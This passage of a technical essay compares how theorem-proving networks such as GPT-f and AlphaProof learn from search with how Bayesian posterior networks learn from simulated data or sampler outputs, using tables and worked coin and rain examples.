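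For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also runs the training loop after it receives the problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases, and a copy of the network trains on the ones it proves or disproves. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad this way, in two to three days each.

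The four provers learned from human proofs as well as from the search results listed here:

| Prover and test | Policy learns | Value network learns | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f, Metamath (validation) | Steps of proofs found | Whether the search proved a goal | 42.9% (2 attempts) | 56.5% (32 attempts) |
| GPT-f in Lean, miniF2F (test) | Steps of proofs found | Length of a goal's proof, infinite if none found | 29.6% (1 attempt) | 36.6% (64 attempts) |
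| HyperTree Proof Search, Metamath (test) | Steps of the shortest proof found | Chance of proving a goal | 65.6% (8 attempts) | 72.4% (32 attempts) |
| AlphaProof, PutnamBench (test) | Steps of proofs and disproofs found | Steps left in the longest branch | 27.9% (2 minutes on one chip) | 39.4% (12 hours on one chip) |

miniF2F is a collection of mostly high-school competition problems, and PutnamBench comes from an American undergraduate competition. With the extra training on variants, AlphaProof's score on PutnamBench rose to 56.1%, at a cost of 500 chip-days per problem.

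Each attempt in this table is a whole search, so these rates are not comparable with those of a chess network that chooses its move in one forward pass. GPT-f in Lean solved 29.6% of miniF2F problems with one attempt and only 34.5% with eight. If every problem had a 29.6% chance of being solved on each attempt, eight attempts would have solved 94%. The prover therefore solved some problems nearly every time and most almost never.

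### What happens to a failed branch

When the search has proved 3 + 2 = 5, the policy's training data pair that goal with the tactic B = 4 + 1. Training raises the probability of this tactic. The probability of B = 6 falls only because the probabilities of all tactics must add up to 1, and the same is true of tactics that the search never tried. Other kinds of training data would keep more information about the failure:

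| Training data | What they record about B = 6 |
|---|---|
| Steps of the finished proof | Nothing |
| Visit counts | The search spent little time on it |
| Value targets | The search did not prove 6 = 5 |
| Negative examples for the policy | This tactic should become less likely here |
| A written trace | "Try B = 6. That needs 6 = 5, which is false. Go back." |

Only the trace includes the reason for the failure. Opedal and colleagues trained models on similar traces for proofs written in English, but provers that use Lean or Metamath have mostly relied on the other kinds of data.

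Lample and colleagues compared several choices of training data for the policy. Trained in AlphaZero's style, on tactics from every goal that the search had visited often, the prover solved 51.6% of Metamath validation theorems in eight attempts. Training only on proofs of the original theorems raised this to 57.4%, and keeping only the shortest proof of each raised it to 68.6%. In a simpler system for proving equations, the three figures were 37.5%, 37.5% and 71.3%. Leaving out failed branches helped much less than choosing short proofs. On Metamath test theorems, which the prover had not practised on, the full gap between these choices was only three percentage points.

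Failed goals are more useful for training a value network. GPT-f proved 42.6% of validation theorems at the start. After two rounds of training, it proved 43.2% if it had learned only from new proofs, and 47.2% if it had also learned to predict which goals the search would fail to prove. But this prediction changed the order in which the search examined goals, so the gain does not show that the policy itself had learned to avoid bad tactics.

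A missing proof is weak evidence that a goal is false, because the search may have run out of time. In the equation system, Lample and colleagues trained the critic to give a value of 0 to every goal without a proof. The prover then solved 63.1% of the problems, slightly fewer than the 65.6% it solved with no critic. When the critic instead learned the search's estimate for unfinished goals, the prover solved 78.1%. On Metamath, the choice of training target made little difference.

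AlphaProof discards all failed attempts. Although its developers call the method reinforcement learning, its policy learns by imitating successful proofs, and its value network learns only from goals that have proofs. AlphaProof can still learn from a false statement by disproving it. Given 3 + 2 = 6, for example, it could prove that 3 + 2 is not 6 and learn from that proof. But a false subgoal that the search abandons on the way to another proof produces no training example.

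Some provers do learn from individual failures. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), Lean scores each tactic as well as the whole proof. These scores can identify tactics that Lean rejects, but a soundness check would still accept B = 6. *MathAdv* (2026) found that current provers make this kind of mistake, sometimes choosing a valid command that cannot establish the claim, such as one for linear arithmetic when the proof depends on divisibility. It concludes that provers need to get better at recognising whether a step makes progress.

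Even so, a policy trained only on successful steps could learn to look ahead. Leela's training data contain no lines of play either, yet its network represents later moves. A network that represented the subgoal 4 + 1 = 5, and the fact that a definition proves it, could use that information to choose B = 4 + 1. Finished proofs also contain problems of many depths, since each step leaves goals closer to completion, and mixed depths helped small transformers learn to trace paths through graphs. But the data don't directly train the network to compare a good tactic with a bad one that looks promising. The network might learn to make such comparisons anyway, or it might learn which tactics usually suit which kinds of goal.

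### Models that write whole proofs

Many recent provers write a complete proof before Lean checks any of it. A step-by-step prover receives the new goals after every tactic, while a whole-proof model has to infer what each tactic leaves to prove. *LeanTree* (2025) compared the two approaches using Llemma-7B for both. The model did worse when it wrote one tactic at a time without seeing the current goals than when it wrote the whole proof at once. Showing it the goals improved its results.

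Provers can also explore without a tree search in several ways. The simplest is to sample many proofs and keep any that Lean accepts. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compares provers that get 32 or 1,024 attempts at each problem. Sampling like this is an explicit search over whole proofs, with Lean as the evaluator, although no attempt uses the results of another.

Other systems revise their failed proofs. The prover in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) receives its previous attempt together with Lean's error message, then writes a new version. In early tests, it often repeated the failed proof or wrote one very like it. The developers therefore added a program to keep track of failed branches, which the network did not do reliably even with the last failure in its input. The program recognises when a proof attempt returns to an earlier state and gives the network a short record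 of the dead end.

A model can also explore in the text it writes before or between the formal steps. Kimina-Prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, both from 2025, mix explanations in ordinary language with formal proof. As with other written search, the text may guide the proof or only give the network more computation. In *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), the model receives a rough idea and a detailed written plan for the proof, which stay fixed while a step-by-step search tries different tactics. The plan narrows the options before the search begins, but the search can still depart from it.

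In 2025, AlphaProof, which uses tree search, clearly outperformed two provers without it on difficult problems. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof solved 27.9% of their PutnamBench test problems at its smallest reported budget, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 5.3% and Kimina-Prover 1.6% at their largest. The comparison does not isolate the effect of tree search, because the systems also differed in training data and computing power.

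PutnamBench is no longer a hard test for the strongest systems. In April 2026, *Compile to Compress* (2026) reported that a model with about 32 billion parameters had solved 110 of the 672 problems, the most for a prover of its size. By September, five systems had solved all of them, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026). These scores measure the combined performance of the network, search and checker. To measure the network's contribution, researchers would have to limit the search and test the network on harder problems.

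### New ability or better odds

Expert iteration can only train a network on proofs that the search has already found. One view is therefore that it merely concentrates probability on proofs that the original network would have reached with enough attempts. If so, the advantage of training should shrink as the number of attempts grows. The results of Polu and colleagues allow a rough test. These are their success rates before and after the full training loop:

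| Problems | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's library, test | 56.5% → 62.9% | 66.9% → 71.6% | 73.7% → 76.3% |
| miniF2F, test | 25.9% → 29.6% | 31.1% → 34.5% | 33.6% → 36.6% |
| miniF2F, validation | 28.5% → 33.6% | 35.5% → 41.2% | 41.2% → 47.3% |

On theorems from Lean's library, the gain falls from 6.4 points with one attempt to 2.6 points with 64, as one would expect if training mostly made existing proofs easier to find. The gain hardly shrinks on the competition problems and grows slightly on the validation set, so on both, the trained model found proofs that the original model did not find in 64 attempts.

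Polu and colleagues also tested the loop on artificial inequalities with seven levels of difficulty. The prover had a few human-written proofs of easy inequalities but none at the hardest level. After repeated rounds of search and training, it proved six of the hardest inequalities, while repeated searches with the unchanged model proved none. Polu and colleagues describe this as the emergence of new capabilities.

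Larger experiments gave similar results. In Lample and colleagues' experiments, a fixed model levelled off after proving 66% of the Metamath validation theorems, while the version that kept learning proved more than 74% with the same number of attempts. AlphaProof's final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 simulations. Its earlier versions did not reach that rate even with far more search.

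Someone who holds the first view could reply that no experiment makes unlimited attempts. A language model gives almost every possible proof some probability, so almost any proof is reachable in principle. But suppose a proof has six steps and the model gives each correct tactic a probability of 1%. It would write the whole proof about once in a trillion attempts, which is too rare for any real search to find it. If training on easier problems raised each probability to 30%, the model would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts.

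The disagreement therefore depends partly on what counts as reachable. Within one round, training makes the proofs already found more likely. Over many rounds, it can lead to proofs that no practical search with the original network would find, provided there are enough problems of intermediate difficulty between the easy ones and the hard ones. This is a real gain in ability, but a network could achieve it by learning better heuristics, without searching internally.

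### No direct evidence of lookahead

No published study appears to test whether a theorem prover's policy network looks ahead. Hubert and colleagues describe AlphaProof's network as "internalizing effective proof strategies" because it needs fewer simulations as training progresses. But a network that had learned better rules for matching tactics to goals would also need less search.

The closest work on a prover's internals is *Steering Language Models for Theorem Proving* (2025). Kirtania and Iyer compared a model's activations on prompts with and without informal reasoning, then added the average difference to its activations while it was proving theorems. This raised the miniF2F success rate of InternLM2.5-StepProver, a model trained by expert iteration, from 48.2% to 66.4%. Two other models gained less than four points. Steering also led the models to write comments in ordinary language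 alongside their tactics, so the improvement may have come from the extra text. Kirtania and Iyer did not look for representations of later goals or tactics.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) comes closer to finding lookahead, but it studied transformers that solve logic problems, not provers that work in Lean. Probes of the networks' activations could identify which intermediate statements were provable, and were more accurate in models with more layers. This suggests that the networks work forwards from the given facts and mark what follows. Even if they use this information, they could be deriving every consequence without comparing alternative proofs.

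Lean would suit a direct test because it can report the exact goals that follow from any tactic. Lample and colleagues give a short proof that n + k ≤ m + k whenever n ≤ m. The first tactic, induction on k, leaves two subgoals, and the assumption n ≤ m proves the first, n + 0 ≤ m + 0. Researchers could weaken the assumption to n ≤ m + 1, which makes the theorem false but still allows the induction, and use activation patching to see whether information about the assumption affects the choice of the first tactic. To rule out a simple association between the assumption and the tactic, they would also need to find a representation of the first subgoal and show that altering it changes the choice. A test for internal search would need theorems with two plausible first tactics, one of which fails several steps later.

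## Bayesian inference networks: simulated pairs and sampler-made targets

Theorem provers learn from proofs that people or searches have already found. Developers can train a network to compute posteriors without solved problems, by picking a hypothesis first and then simulating data from it. They can also train it on the output of a slow sampler, much as AlphaZero's developers trained a policy network on visit counts. If the sampler is accurate, both methods reward exactly the same answers, so there is little reason to expect the second to produce a network that works more like the sampler, even though it looks much more like imitating a search.

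### Training on simulated pairs

Developers call the method that starts from a hypothesis neural posterior estimation. It works as follows:

1. Draw a hypothesis θ from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset x from that hypothesis.
3. Show x to the network and adjust its weights to raise q(θ | x), the probability it gives to θ.

Each pair of a hypothesis θ and a dataset x is a sample from their joint distribution. Training minimises the average of −log q(θ | x) over all the pairs, where q is the network's estimate of the posterior. There are often a million or more pairs, according to *Conditional diffusions for amortized neural posterior estimation* (Chen, Bansal and Scott, 2025).

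If a program simulates 1,000 fair coins and 1,000 biased coins that land heads 80% of the time, and tosses each one three times, about 125 fair coins and 512 biased ones will show three heads. The network then receives the same input about 637 times, and "biased" is the right answer in about 80% of those cases. If the network gives "biased" a probability of 50%, its average loss on these coins is 0.69. A probability of 80% lowers the loss to 0.50, the minimum. That 80% is the posterior probability that a coin is biased after three heads, although nobody calculated it to produce the training data.

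The same reasoning works for any model. A joint sample has probability p(θ) p(x | θ), which by Bayes' rule equals p(x) p(θ | x). The pairs would look no different if the dataset came first and the hypothesis were an exact draw from its posterior. For one dataset x, the average loss is therefore

−∫ p(θ | x) log q(θ | x) dθ = H[p(θ | x)] + KL[p(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x)]

H, the entropy of the posterior, measures the posterior's uncertainty and does not depend on the network. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's distribution is from the posterior. It is zero if the two are equal and positive otherwise. The loss is therefore lowest when the network returns the exact posterior for every dataset the simulator can produce. Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2024) state the same result in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*.

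When the hypotheses are continuous, the network has to represent a probability density over them. Many systems use a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns random noise into posterior draws. A second network usually compresses the dataset into a short list of numbers first.

### A coin with an unknown bias

Suppose the coin's chance of heads has a uniform prior from 0 to 1, and the coin lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses. The posterior has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.131. A program that estimates the mean by averaging 400 independent posterior draws will typically be off by 0.131 / √400, or about 0.0065. To halve the error, it needs 1,600 draws.

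A network can learn a formula instead:

posterior mean = (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2)

Here the formula gives 8/12, with no sampling error. The network could learn this formula even if every training target came from 400 draws, because the targets that are too high and too low average out over many examples. It would then be more accurate than the sampler that produced its targets, without doing any sampling, just as a network that learned the XOR rule could play Nim without searching.

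### Training on a sampler's output

In the other method, developers choose a set of datasets, run a compute-intensive sampler or a numerical integration on each one, and train the network on the results. *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) credits Snelson and Ghahramani (2005) with first training compact models on Bayesian predictions. The best-known early example with neural networks is *Bayesian Dark Knowledge* (Korattikara, Rathod and colleagues, 2015).

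Their hypotheses were the possible weights of a neural network. Many settings of the weights fit a small training set about equally well, and a Bayesian prediction averages over them. To draw such settings, the researchers used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is ordinary training with random noise added at each step. They then trained a single student network to reproduce the average prediction. On a small classification problem, they compared each predictor with a much longer run of a more exact sampler:

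| Predictor | Parameters stored | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 40 | 0.246 |
| Average of about 1,000 sampled networks | 40,000 | 0.007 |
| Student, one layer of 10 units | 40 | 0.031 |
| Student, one layer of 100 units | 400 | 0.014 |
| Student, two layers of 10 units | 140 | 0.009 |

The best student came almost as close to the reference as its teacher, using one run of a small network instead of a thousand runs. On handwritten digits, the student misclassified 1.31% of test images, compared with 1.27% for the teacher and 1.54% for an ordinary network. *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) extended the method from predictions to other posterior averages. *Assessing the Robustness of Bayesian Dark Knowledge to Posterior Uncertainty* (2019) found that a student with the teacher's architecture may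 fall short when the posterior is more uncertain.

Bayesian Dark Knowledge used one fixed dataset for each student. The student could make predictions for new inputs based on that dataset, but a new dataset would have required a new sampling run and a new student. A network that accepts any dataset needs a sampler run for every dataset in its training set, so producing the targets takes far more computation.

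### Why a costly target does not reward sampling

Let r(x) be the distribution from which developers choose datasets, and s(θ | x) the distribution of the sampler's draws. Training on those draws minimises the average of −log q(θ | x), with x drawn from r and θ from s. If the datasets come from the same simulator as before, r(x) equals p(x), and if the sampler is exact, s(θ | x) equals p(θ | x). When both conditions hold, the loss is the same as for simulated pairs.

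The hypothesis in a joint sample is already an exact posterior draw for its dataset, and the simulator produces it with very little computation. A sampler that runs for an hour to return one exact draw for a dataset adds nothing to the training data that the simulator could not have supplied. More draws for the same dataset make the target less noisy but do not change any network's average loss. Even a network too small to represent the posterior therefore has the same best approximation whether it trains on simulated pairs or exact sampler draws.

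Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) argue in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that if a network learns with a squared-error loss to predict a quantity calculated from a single random draw, its output converges to the average over all draws, even when nobody could compute that average directly. The loss depends on the network's outputs and the targets, not on how much computation produced either.

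One might object that the coin is too easy, and that a network facing a hard posterior, such as that of a mixture model, would have to sample. Suppose 50 measurements come from three groups with unknown averages, and nobody recorded which group each came from. There are 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, ways to assign them. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (Kucharský and Bürkner, 2025) describes the joint posterior over the assignments and the groups' parameters as notoriously too complex to calculate analytically. For any given parameter values, a program can quickly calculate how likely each measurement is to belong to each group, but the posterior also requires an integral over all parameter values, for which no short formula is known.

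A network might handle this problem by generating several possible groupings and comparing how well they explain the data, which would be internal search. Or it might find clusters with rules of thumb and correct for typical errors. The difficulty of the posterior may well affect which method it learns, but that difficulty is the same whether the targets come from a simulator or a sampler.

### Noise, bias and missing modes

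The two methods differ once the sampler is imperfect or the training data are limited. Noise is the least serious difference. For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, the hypothesis in a joint sample typically misses the posterior mean by 0.131, whereas an average of 400 draws misses it by 0.0065. But 400 simulated coins with seven heads would give the same information, and simulating 4,400 coins would supply about that many, because all 11 possible numbers of heads are equally likely under a uniform prior. With richer data, almost no dataset appears twice and the network has to generalise from similar ones, so cleaner targets may help more. They might also change which procedure the network learns, even though the best possible answers are the same with either kind of target.

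Bias is more harmful because it does not average out. A Markov chain's early draws depend on where it started, and statisticians call this period burn-in. Suppose a sampler for the coin always starts at 0.5 and moves, on average, a tenth of the remaining distance to the posterior mean at each step. After 20 steps, its average draw is 0.646 instead of 0.667. A network trained on a million such chains would learn a value very close to 0.646.

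In this case, the sampler's procedure does introduce an error into its targets, but the network can reproduce it without running the chain, because the biased answer is 0.061 plus 0.878 times the true posterior mean. Korattikara and colleagues noted that their own sampler slightly biased the predictions of both teacher and student, and suggested using a more exact one where accuracy matters more than training time.

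A sampler can also miss whole regions of the posterior. Kucharský and Bürkner describe "trapping states" in mixture models, which a chain may take an enormous number of steps to leave. In 1993, Matthews constructed the witch's hat, a distribution with a tall, narrow peak on a wide, flat brim, for which the time a standard sampler needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If a chain never leaves one peak, the training target contains only that peak, and a network that matches it perfectly will wrongly give the other peaks no probability. Simulated pairs avoid this problem because the simulator draws each hypothesis independently from the prior, so every peak appears in the right proportion.

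The network may still miss some of the peaks. Chen and colleagues trained two networks of about the same size, a normalizing flow and a diffusion model, on simulated pairs from a model whose posterior has many ridges. The flow missed many of the ridges, and the diffusion model, which turns noise into a posterior draw over many small steps, reproduced them much better.

### The number and choice of examples

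Sampler-made targets are slow to compute, which limits how many examples a network can learn from. *From Mice to Trains* (2026) compared running times on a simple model of graphs. Markov chain Monte Carlo took 33 minutes for 500 graphs, or about four seconds each. Training a network on simulated pairs took 38 minutes, and the trained network then produced 500 posterior draws for each of the 500 graphs in 0.92 seconds. At four seconds per graph, sampler-made targets for a million training graphs would have taken about 46 days.

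In return, developers can choose which datasets to include. A simulator generates datasets that are likely under the model, and real data may look quite different. A sampler can supply a target for any dataset, including a real one whose true hypothesis is unknown. Korattikara and colleagues noted that where a student network is accurate depends on the data it is trained on. In their small classification problem, they therefore trained the student on points from the whole input area, including points far from any observation. If a network has enough capacity, its best answer for every training dataset is still the posterior, however common or rare that dataset is, but a smaller network will be more accurate on the common ones.

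### When the network guides the sampler

Expert iteration has a close counterpart in Bayesian inference. *Approximate Inference with Amortised MCMC* (Li, Turner and Liu, 2017) ran a few Markov chain steps from each hypothesis a network proposed, then trained the network to produce the improved hypotheses directly. The next round of chains then started from better proposals. A valid Markov chain step never increases a distribution's KL divergence from the posterior, just as a good search should not make a policy worse.

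The posterior is also the fixed point of this loop. Once the network's proposals follow the posterior exactly, further chain steps don't change their distribution, so the network has nothing more to learn. This is true whether a chain runs for one step or fifty, so even here the best possible network doesn't need to copy the chain.

Li and colleagues warn, however, that the loop may not converge. The quality of the chain made a large difference when they used the method to train a model that generates handwritten digits. Replacing chains of 5 large steps with chains of 50 small ones that covered about the same distance raised the average log-likelihood of test images from −89.4 to −78.2 (higher is better). Such a loop can also preserve mistakes. If the network stops proposing hypotheses near one peak, short chains that start elsewhere will rarely reach it, so the training targets will leave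 it out as well.

Several recent systems train on simulated pairs and use a sampler only after training. In *Compositional neural networks for multimodal X-ray and neutron scattering inversion* (2026), a sampler starts from the network's draws and checks hypotheses against the likelihood, so the network's errors matter less as the chains run. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) reviews another approach, in which a network transforms the posterior into a simpler shape that an ordinary sampler can explore quickly.

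Letting the network replace part of the sampler is riskier. Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues built a Markov chain in which networks update some of the unknowns, with no test to reject bad updates (*Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, 2026). They proved that the networks' average error can be arbitrarily small while the chain settles on an almost entirely wrong distribution. This can happen if the errors occur in states that are rare under the true posterior. These errors barely raise the average, but once the chain enters such states, the faulty updates can keep it there.

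In practice, their results were much better than this worst case. They tested the chain on a model of mathematics scores for 256,416 pupils, with 21,757 unknowns, and trained a classifier to tell its draws from those of an exact sampler. The classifier was right 50.8% of the time for the nine unknowns shared by all countries, barely better than guessing, but 76.4% for all the unknowns together. The exact sampler was also about ten times faster on this model, because simple formulas exist for its updates. On a model of bicycle rentals with no such formulas, the network-assisted chain was more than three times as efficient as a standard sampler for the larger sets of stations.

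### Objectives that use only prior times likelihood

Training can also work without simulated data or a sampler. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) need only the prior times the likelihood for each hypothesis they try. They learn the posterior together with the hard-to-compute sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule.

For the coin that is either fair or biased, with three heads in a row, the products are 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.0625 for "fair" and 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.256 for "biased". The network has to find a probability for each hypothesis and a total Z such that

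probability × Z = prior × likelihood

holds for both. The only solution is Z = 0.3185, with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.80. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, so it is zero only at the exact posterior.

A GFlowNet builds more complicated hypotheses, such as diagrams of causes and effects, one piece at a time. Its loss compares the probability of the whole sequence of steps with the product of the finished hypothesis's prior and likelihood. Jain and colleagues write that the computationally demanding "search" that Markov chain Monte Carlo performs for each problem now takes place during training. But training has to find the good hypotheses first, since the loss is computed only on hypotheses it tries, so GFlowNets explore during training, for example by mixing in random steps.

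The trained network still spreads its work over several forward passes, as a language model does when it generates text. But it builds only one hypothesis per run, and the method doesn't require it to compare that hypothesis with alternatives. As with the other objectives, the loss depends only on the probabilities.

### Accuracy against reference samplers

Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, measured how close training on simulated pairs comes to the true posterior. They trained a separate transformer for each version of three kinds of statistical model, then tested the transformers on 50 simulated and 17 real datasets. The reference was an exact formula where one existed, and otherwise a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard sampler. They also tested variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the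 posterior of each dataset. A classifier tried to tell each method's draws from the reference draws. A score of 0.5 means that it could not, and a score of 1 means that it could separate them perfectly:

| Statistical model | Transformer, simulated data | Best variational method, simulated data | Transformer, real data | Best variational method, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized linear models | 0.657 | 0.711 | 0.648 | 0.664 |
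| Factor analysis | 0.568 | 0.987 | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.825 | 0.985 | 0.881 | 0.957 |

By this measure, the transformers gave the most accurate approximation in every case, but they did not match the sampler. They did worst on mixtures, which lack a short formula. On another measure of distance, the variational methods came closer than the transformers to the reference for factor analysis on real data. For linear models with 20 or 50 unknowns, the transformers were no better than the alternatives.

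Like playing strength in chess, these scores do not reveal how a network computes its answers.

### Failures on unfamiliar data

Failures on unfamiliar data are more informative. In *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 1,024 simulated pairs of hypotheses and data. Each hypothesis was a list of ten numbers with a standard normal prior, and the data were the same numbers with standard normal noise added. The exact posterior has a short formula, with each mean equal to half the observed number and each variance equal to 1/2. When the observations were centred on 2, two prior standard deviations from the prior mean, the network's posterior collapsed to almost zero variance.

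A network that had learned the formula, or one that generated a wide range of hypotheses and evaluated each correctly against the data, would have been right at any distance from its training data. This network's answers matched the posterior only near its training data, perhaps because it had so few examples. Reuter and colleagues also found that their transformers handled small changes in the data but became less accurate as the changes grew.

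Mishra and colleagues largely repaired the failure by adding a second loss, which Schmitt and colleagues had introduced to reduce the number of simulations needed. For a fixed dataset, prior times likelihood divided by the correct posterior is the same for every hypothesis, and the loss penalises the network when its own posterior makes these ratios differ. For the coin after three heads, the correct posterior gives 0.0625 / 0.196 for "fair" and 0.256 / 0.804 for "biased", and both are about 0.32. If the network wrongly gave both hypotheses a probability of 0.5, the ratios would be 0.125 and 0.512. The loss works on any dataset, including real ones with unknown causes. In the ten-number problem, adding this loss on 32 observations centred on 3 made the network accurate even on data further out, and as few as four observations clearly helped. On air traffic data from 15 European countries,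 the standard network was highly inaccurate for many countries, while the repaired network agreed closely with a reference sampler for all but one.

The problem is especially troublesome when the hypotheses are competing theories, because a dataset that supports one theory may be unlike the data used to train a network on another. In *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, Kucharský, Habermann and colleagues (2025) compared two models, one predicting data around −2 and the other around +2. With a separate network for each model, the comparison was "extremely inaccurate". Among the methods they tried without the extra loss, a single classifier trained on simulated data from both models did best, but it also became less accurate on data far from both models' predictions.

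Developers can reduce the risk by simulating a wider range of situations. In *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, Huang, Lee and He (2026) trained a network to combine a small clinical study with data from earlier patients, and simulated many ways the two groups could differ. The network returns a posterior in about 8 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times faster than the samplers they compared it with, but they consider it valid only for data within the range of the simulations.

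It can be hard to notice when a dataset falls outside that range. *Posterior SBC* (2025) points out that these networks have no equivalent of the convergence checks for Markov chains. Developers can instead simulate new pairs and check, for example, whether the network's 90% intervals contain the true hypothesis 90% of the time. This takes little computation, but a network that ignored the data and always returned the prior would also pass.

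### Is there a sampler inside?

A network could contain a sampler. Each step of Langevin dynamics moves a hypothesis slightly towards higher posterior probability and adds noise. *Learning to Draw Samples with Amortized Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2017) treats T such steps as a network with T layers, and trains settings such as the step size. But the designers built the steps into that network, so the paper does not show that an ordinary network would learn them from a sampler's output.

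Korattikara et al. and Li et al. evaluated their networks' outputs but did not look inside the networks. The 140-parameter student in Bayesian Dark Knowledge was too small to run the teacher's thousand 40-parameter networks and average their predictions, so it must have learned a much more compact description of the result. Its task was easier than that of a network that receives a new dataset each time, because its dataset never changed and the sampling was finished before anyone used the student.

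Some posterior networks compute in many steps. Reuter and colleagues trained a transformer that starts from random noise and runs part of the network repeatedly, moving the noise a little each time until it becomes a posterior draw. This resembles a Markov chain, but they built the repetition into the design and trained on simulated pairs made without a sampler. Each run also produces one hypothesis without comparing it with any other, so the repeated steps alone do not amount to internal search.

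## Where game search and posterior computation differ

Researchers have studied the internals of networks that play chess and Sokoban much more closely than those of networks that compute posteriors. The game results are therefore the best guide to what a posterior network might learn, but they apply only to the extent that the two tasks are alike.

### Picking a branch and averaging over hypotheses

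Suppose one hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.6 and gives rain tomorrow a 90% chance, while its rival has a probability of 0.4 and gives rain a 10% chance. The law of total probability, which de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, derives from the basic rules of probability, weights each prediction by the probability of its hypothesis:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

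A program that picked the likelier hypothesis and reported its prediction would answer 0.9.

Game search picks a single move. In the small tree with moves A and B, minimax returns B, and alpha-beta pruning does so without working out A's exact value. MCTS averages over positions, but as it runs, more and more of its visits go to the best move. A program computing a posterior, by contrast, can safely skip hypotheses only if their combined probability is small. In the rain example, leaving out the second hypothesis would change the answer from 0.58 to 0.9.

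A network can't arrive at 0.58 by following one hypothesis, the way Leela's network can find a winning sacrifice by following one forced line. To search, a posterior network would have to evaluate several hypotheses and keep track of their weights, which is more than anyone has found in Leela. Sums also often have short formulas, as in the coin problem, which a network could use instead of searching. Both points make internal search somewhat less likely in a posterior network than in a chess network, though the second is weaker because some posteriors, such as those of mixture models, have no known short formula.

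### Moving and fixed targets

In expert iteration, the target improves as the network does, whereas the prior and the data fix an exact posterior, which stays the same throughout training.

Early searches in a game-training run use a weak network and so find only short tactics, while later ones find longer tactics. A chess network may therefore train on problems roughly in order of difficulty, which could help it in the way that graphs of mixed depth helped small transformers. A posterior network gets this progression only if its developers provide it, for example by mixing small datasets with large ones. Without it, a posterior network is slightly less likely to learn internal search, but this inference is speculative because nobody seems to have compared fixed and moving targets to test it.

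### Rules, opponents and final results

The rules of chess specify exactly what position follows each move, and every game ends with a result that developers can use to correct the network's estimates. Outside simulations, a posterior network may have to learn from examples what data each hypothesis would produce. A single outcome also provides little evidence about whether a forecast was right, since a 0.58 probability of rain is compatible with both rain and a dry day. Developers can only check such forecasts over many cases, by counting how often it rains when the network outputs 0.58.

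A network that searches internally has to evaluate the alternatives it generates. Learning to do this is harder when the training data doesn't show how well a hypothesis explains the observations, so the lack of clear rules makes internal search less likely. This argument is weak for networks trained on simulated pairs, because the simulator supplies both the rules and the true hypothesis.

A search over hypotheses, however, does not have to allow for an opponent's replies, which may make it easier for a network to learn. Sokoban has no opponent either, and the evidence of internal search is clearest there. But the Sokoban networks' memory may also have helped, so their success is only weak evidence about posterior networks.

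### Mistakes that matter in one task and not the other

A chess program that plays the move its network gives the highest probability will play the same move whether that probability is 58% or 90%. But if the true chance of rain is 58%, forecasting 90% is a serious error, with an average log loss of 1.03 compared with 0.68 for the correct forecast. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) singles out confident errors of this kind as a particular concern.

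Missed alternatives also do less harm in games. When Miłosz and colleagues continued training Leela's network through self-play, they compared two penalties for drifting from the original network. One becomes very large if the new network gives almost no probability to a move that the original gave a high probability. The other mainly penalises giving probability to moves that the original gave little, so it lets the network concentrate on a single move. The network trained with the second penalty concentrated its probability about twice as strongly and dropped the solutions to the hardest puzzles, but the two networks were statistically tied in playing strength. With no penalty, the typical probability of playing a full mate in five fell to 7% of its original level.

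A posterior network that dropped a hypothesis in the same way would give wrong answers to every question that depends on it. Its usual training loss resembles the first penalty and strongly discourages such omissions, so we have some reason to expect the network to represent several hypotheses. This is only weak evidence for internal search, because the loss on visit counts also discourages omissions, and a network can give several answers some probability without comparing them.

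### Planning as inference

Despite these differences, game search and posterior computation have a lot in common. Both can involve far more alternatives than any program could examine, and programs often approximate both by sampling. Planning can even be written as a problem of Bayesian inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives a full derivation, which works as follows for a single choice:

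1. Give each action a a prior probability p(a), before considering how good it is.
2. Invent a yes-or-no variable O, meaning "this choice was optimal", and let its probability grow with the value Q(a) of the action: p(O = yes | a) = exp(Q(a)/τ). The temperature τ sets how strongly value matters. (To keep these probabilities at or below 1, subtract a constant from all the values. It cancels in the next step.)
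3. Treat "O = yes" as if someone had observed it, and apply Bayes' rule:

p(a | O = yes) = p(a) exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ p(b) exp(Q(b)/τ)

An action's probability is thus proportional to its prior times exp(value/temperature). In the small tree, A has a prior of 0.8 and a value of −0.3, while B has a prior of 0.2 and a value of +0.2. B's probability rises to 0.40 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.97 at a temperature of 0.1.

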